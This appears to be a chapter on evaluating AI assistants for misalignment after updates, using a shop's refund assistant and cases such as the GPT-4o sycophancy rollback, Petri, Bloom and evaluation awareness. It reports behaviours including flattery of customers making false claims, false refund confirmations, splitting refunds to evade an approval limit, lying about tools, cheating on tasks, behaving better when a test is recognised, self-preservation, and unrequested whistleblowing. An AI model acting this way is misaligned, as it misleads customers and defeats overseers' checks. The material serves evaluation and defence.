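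Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the same build as the public and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce quality. It also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty March 26 change. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

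## Testing for misalignment after an update

After an update, accuracy tests can miss misalignment because the model still completes the task, and user ratings can miss it because people may like the result. Misaligned behavior may also be rare or appear only in long conversations. Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance of giving in to a customer's false claim each time the customer makes it. The assistant will usually pass a single-message test, but a customer who makes the claim ten times has about an 18% chance of succeeding.

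### Three cases for the refund assistant

The first case tests for flattery. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and on day 45 a customer writes, "I work in retail, so I know I have 60 days." The assistant replies, "You're quite right, and it's a pleasure to deal with an expert!" The reply doesn't propose a refund, so every check on payments passes.

A metamorphic test can catch an assistant that goes along with a customer's false claim. The developer sends the same facts once with a neutral question ("Can I still return this?") and once with the false claim, and checks that the assistant gives the same deadline both times. If the harness requires a yes-or-no field for whether the order is still returnable, code can compare the answers. The field may be right even when the message flatters the customer, so a grader given the refund policy also has to read the message. The test set should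 also include confident customers who are right, because otherwise an assistant that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score.

In the second case, the assistant writes "We have refunded 38 euros" without calling `issue_refund`. A golden-set case that requires a payment will fail, because no money has left the account. But if the customer wasn't owed a refund, the final state is correct and the check passes even though the reply is false. To catch this, the shop has to compare the reply with the log of actions. It can also remove the assistant's opportunity to make the false claim by having the harness write the confirmation after the payment succeeds.

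In the third case, a customer is owed 150 euros for a coffee machine, and the assistant tries to avoid the approval limit by making two payments of 75 euros. The permitted-action check in `decide` sends the second payment to staff, but the developer should still count these attempts in live tests, since a model that works around one rule may also work around rules that no code enforces.

Two payments can also have a legitimate reason, for example if the order contained two faulty items at 75 euros each. To check whether the limit is the reason, the developer can raise it to 200 euros in a test copy of the policy and rerun the case. If the assistant then makes a single payment, it was probably splitting the refund to avoid approval.

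### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case of an update that passed its tests but made a model behave worse, GPT-4o became sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or of their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

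OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that in some cases the memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

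An extra signal can change which response training favours. Suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings are added with weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.4w and 0.7 + 0.9w. The frank reply has the higher total when w is below 0.6, and the flattering one does when w is above 0.6.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model were concerned about the change in tone and style. Some also said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

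No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made that research part of the process. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It therefore had to weigh favorable test results against a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

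The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on such a test whether or not its advice was good.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

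OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release, even on qualitative evidence. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but said it would announce such updates in future.

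In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B results overrule its testers. That judgment has the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases would have been stopped if testers had a veto. When testers say that "something feels off", a team can instead ask them for examples and write a test around those before it decides.

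### Replaying real conversations

Tests for known problems will miss the ones that nobody has thought of. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced an alternative called "production evaluations", which replays real conversations with the new model before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave a fuller account in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

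The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and search the replies for new kinds of misconduct. Graders then measure how often each known kind occurs. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the released model will misbehave, and the researchers check it later by running the same graders on real traffic.

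They tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, tracking 20 kinds of misconduct. These are some of the results for the update from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
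| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the first row, lying about tools, which includes inventing their results. This became about three times as common, and the forecast was nearly exact. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, one of the harms that OpenAI had linked to sycophancy, but the rate rose to two and a half times its old level.

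OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The simulation also did better than a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past. Over three updates, 13 rates of disallowed content, such as hate or harassment, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

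A harder test is to compare the simulation with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that much in those categories, and a developer can't know beforehand which categories those will be. The researchers had also improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the results from real use.

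Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Some rates didn't match even when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without such differences, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more reliable.

Tools make realistic simulation harder, because an unreleased model can't be allowed to send real emails or change live files. In simulations of 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second language model generated the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those resources, the figure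 was 11.6%. In these simulations, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

The shop can use the same method on its own conversations, replaying each one up to a customer's message with the real prompt and harness but a stand-in for `issue_refund`. Unlike a shadow run, the replay can use last month's messages and finish in an afternoon. Detecting rare misconduct takes a large sample, though. At GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools, 1,000 replies would contain about two cases. To tell the old rate from the new one with a 90% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the shop would need about 11,500 replies per version.

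The simulation covers only the next reply, so it may miss an assistant that gives in after a long argument. OpenAI says it can't measure misconduct that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Few companies have enough conversations to measure such rates, and outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the rates in real use.

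Ninety-five percent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is a wide range, though the researchers call them surprisingly accurate. The data were more useful for ranking models. Within each kind of misconduct, the models' order on WildChat correlated with their order in real use, at 0.57 on average. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

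The results were weakest for programs like the shop's. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misconduct linked to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains mostly short chats without tools, where such misconduct can rarely occur. A shop that wants to know how often its assistant invents refunds needs conversations in which the assistant can make refunds.

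### Automated audits with Petri and Bloom

Replayed conversations rarely contain the situations where serious misconduct would occur. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, creates such situations. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and talks to the model under test over many turns. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy, so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

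The first trial ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. In one group of scenarios, models found evidence of wrongdoing in their employer's files, and some tried to report it to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns. A model that acts without being asked in an artificial scenario may therefore have misunderstood the situation, so someone has to read the transcript to judge its behaviour.

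Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios. Two auditors ran each scenario, and three judges from different companies scored the results, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. Newer models generally behaved better than their predecessors, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribing them when questioned. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often models misbehave in real use, because they depend on how many scenarios invite a given behaviour.

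Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures one behaviour at a time. It writes many scenarios from a description of the behaviour, runs them with a simulated user and simulated tools, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Anthropic published results for 16 models on four behaviours, with 100 conversations per behaviour, repeated three times.

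Some differences between versions were large. In scenarios about self-preservation, the rate fell from 85% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 10% for Opus 4.5, and from 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 7% for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. A good result on one behaviour didn't guarantee good results on the others. Kimi K2 Thinking went along with users' delusions in only 2% of conversations but had rates of 42% to 74% on the other three behaviours. Claude Opus 4.5 went along with delusions in 0% of conversations, though a model with a true rate of 1% could still show no cases in 300 conversations.

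To test the Bloom tool, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways, such as flattering users or promoting themselves. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, a review of the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

The results depend on which model grades the transcripts and which plays the user. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.86, and GPT-5's at 0.47. Part of Claude's advantage probably came from the judge's instructions, which the researchers had refined by studying the mistakes of Claude models. When GPT-5 played the user, a model secretly instructed to become ever more cheerful seemed almost normal, although other evaluators had clearly exposed it.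 A team comparing two versions of its assistant should therefore use the same grader and simulated user for both, and read some of the transcripts.

For the shop, a Bloom test could start from the description "tells a customer that it has paid a refund when no payment succeeded". Petri's third version makes the results more relevant to a real product because, according to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can run the scenarios with the system prompt and harness the model uses in production. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool doesn't depend on a company whose models it tests.

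### When the model recognises the test

All these audits assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *Evaluation awareness*, when a model recognizes that it is being tested, weakens that assumption. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Its effect on a comparison between versions can be large. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, m₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and m₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

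m = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀.

Suppose both the old and the new model misbehave in 10% of runs when they don't suspect a test and in 1% when they do. If the old model recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8.2%. If the new one recognises 80%, its rate is 2.8%. The new model looks much safer, but both would misbehave in 10% of runs with real customers, assuming neither model mistakes them for testers.

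Developers report a model's awareness of being tested in *system cards*, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. In 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that evaluators at Anthropic and two outside organisations had found this model much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, and that it apparently behaved unusually well in them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it doesn't trust these results to represent behaviour in real situations, because the model so often said that it was in a test.

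Newer models still show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but significantly more likely to mention that it was being evaluated. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated but didn't always put it into words, so searching its replies for remarks about tests undercounts how often it recognizes them.

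Anthropic also uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal state, to look for awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), these readings linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore get an idea of a in the formula, but not of the difference between m₁ and m₀.

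That difference can go in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, using a task that could be solved by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed almost entirely honest until peralice read some runs closely and found that the model had misstated which numbers its code used.

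Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real work. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real work.

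The better remedy for a model's awareness of being tested is therefore to make tests more like real use, because a developer can't correct for that awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, but after an update the new model continues a conversation that another model began, and it might notice this.

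Making a test more realistic can also distort what it measures. Petri 2.0 rewrote scenarios and filtered out implausible messages, which lowered evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several models then took fewer unrequested actions. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities for misconduct had become less obvious and some models overlooked them. For the shop, a drop in split refunds counts as an improvement only if the assistant still met cases where splitting a refund would have avoided the need for approval.

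### What the shop can check and what only the developer can

The shop has the payment records, the refund policy and the conversations in which the assistant uses both, which the model's developer doesn't have. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT excluded business accounts and requests through its API, the interface that programs such as the support assistant use. Its published forecasts therefore provide little evidence about refunds, and the shop can't assume that the provider has tested for the three cases above.

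| Question | Application team | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant invent or split a refund? | Can check against its own records | Can't check without those records |
| Does it agree with customers who misstate the policy? | Can test with its own policy | Can test sycophancy in general |
| Did a new reward signal make it flatter people? | Can see only the result | Can compare training runs |
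| Did it recognise a test without saying so? | Can't tell from the replies | Can look for signs inside the model |
| Does it do something harmful in one conversation in 100,000? | Rarely has enough traffic | Can estimate this for traffic it may analyse |

Some kinds of misconduct are defined by the model's reasoning as well as its reply. OpenAI, for example, counts a fact as fabricated if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. The shop sees only the reply, so it can find out that a delivery date is wrong but not whether the model fabricated it or made a mistake. For many decisions the difference doesn't matter. For example, the shop should block a release that gives customers wrong delivery dates in either case.

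The shop can still use the developer's system card to decide what to test. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common as sycophancy fell. A shop that moves to this model could add cases in which a customer with a good claim should get a plain yes, and have the grader check whether the reply lectures the customer.

### When the shop fine-tunes a model

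A team that trains a model further on its own examples takes over part of the developer's work. If the team does this to teach the assistant the shop's style, and then tests only labels, refunds and style, it could easily miss *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misconduct that results from training on a narrow task.

The best-known example is a study by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Longterm Wiki, training on 6,000 examples of insecure code led to misaligned behaviour well beyond programming, about 20% of the time for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. These rates depend on the questions the researchers asked, so they don't predict how often a support assistant would misbehave. But the higher rate for GPT-4.1 suggests that a team can't rely on an earlier safety check when it repeats the same training on a newer model.

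The assistant could learn similar lessons from the shop's old conversations. If some employees stalled customers with invented delivery dates, it may learn that deceiving people is acceptable, and not only about deliveries. The shop should remove such replies before training. Afterwards, it should run the same broad audit, including questions unrelated to refunds, on the original and the fine-tuned model, which differ only in that training.
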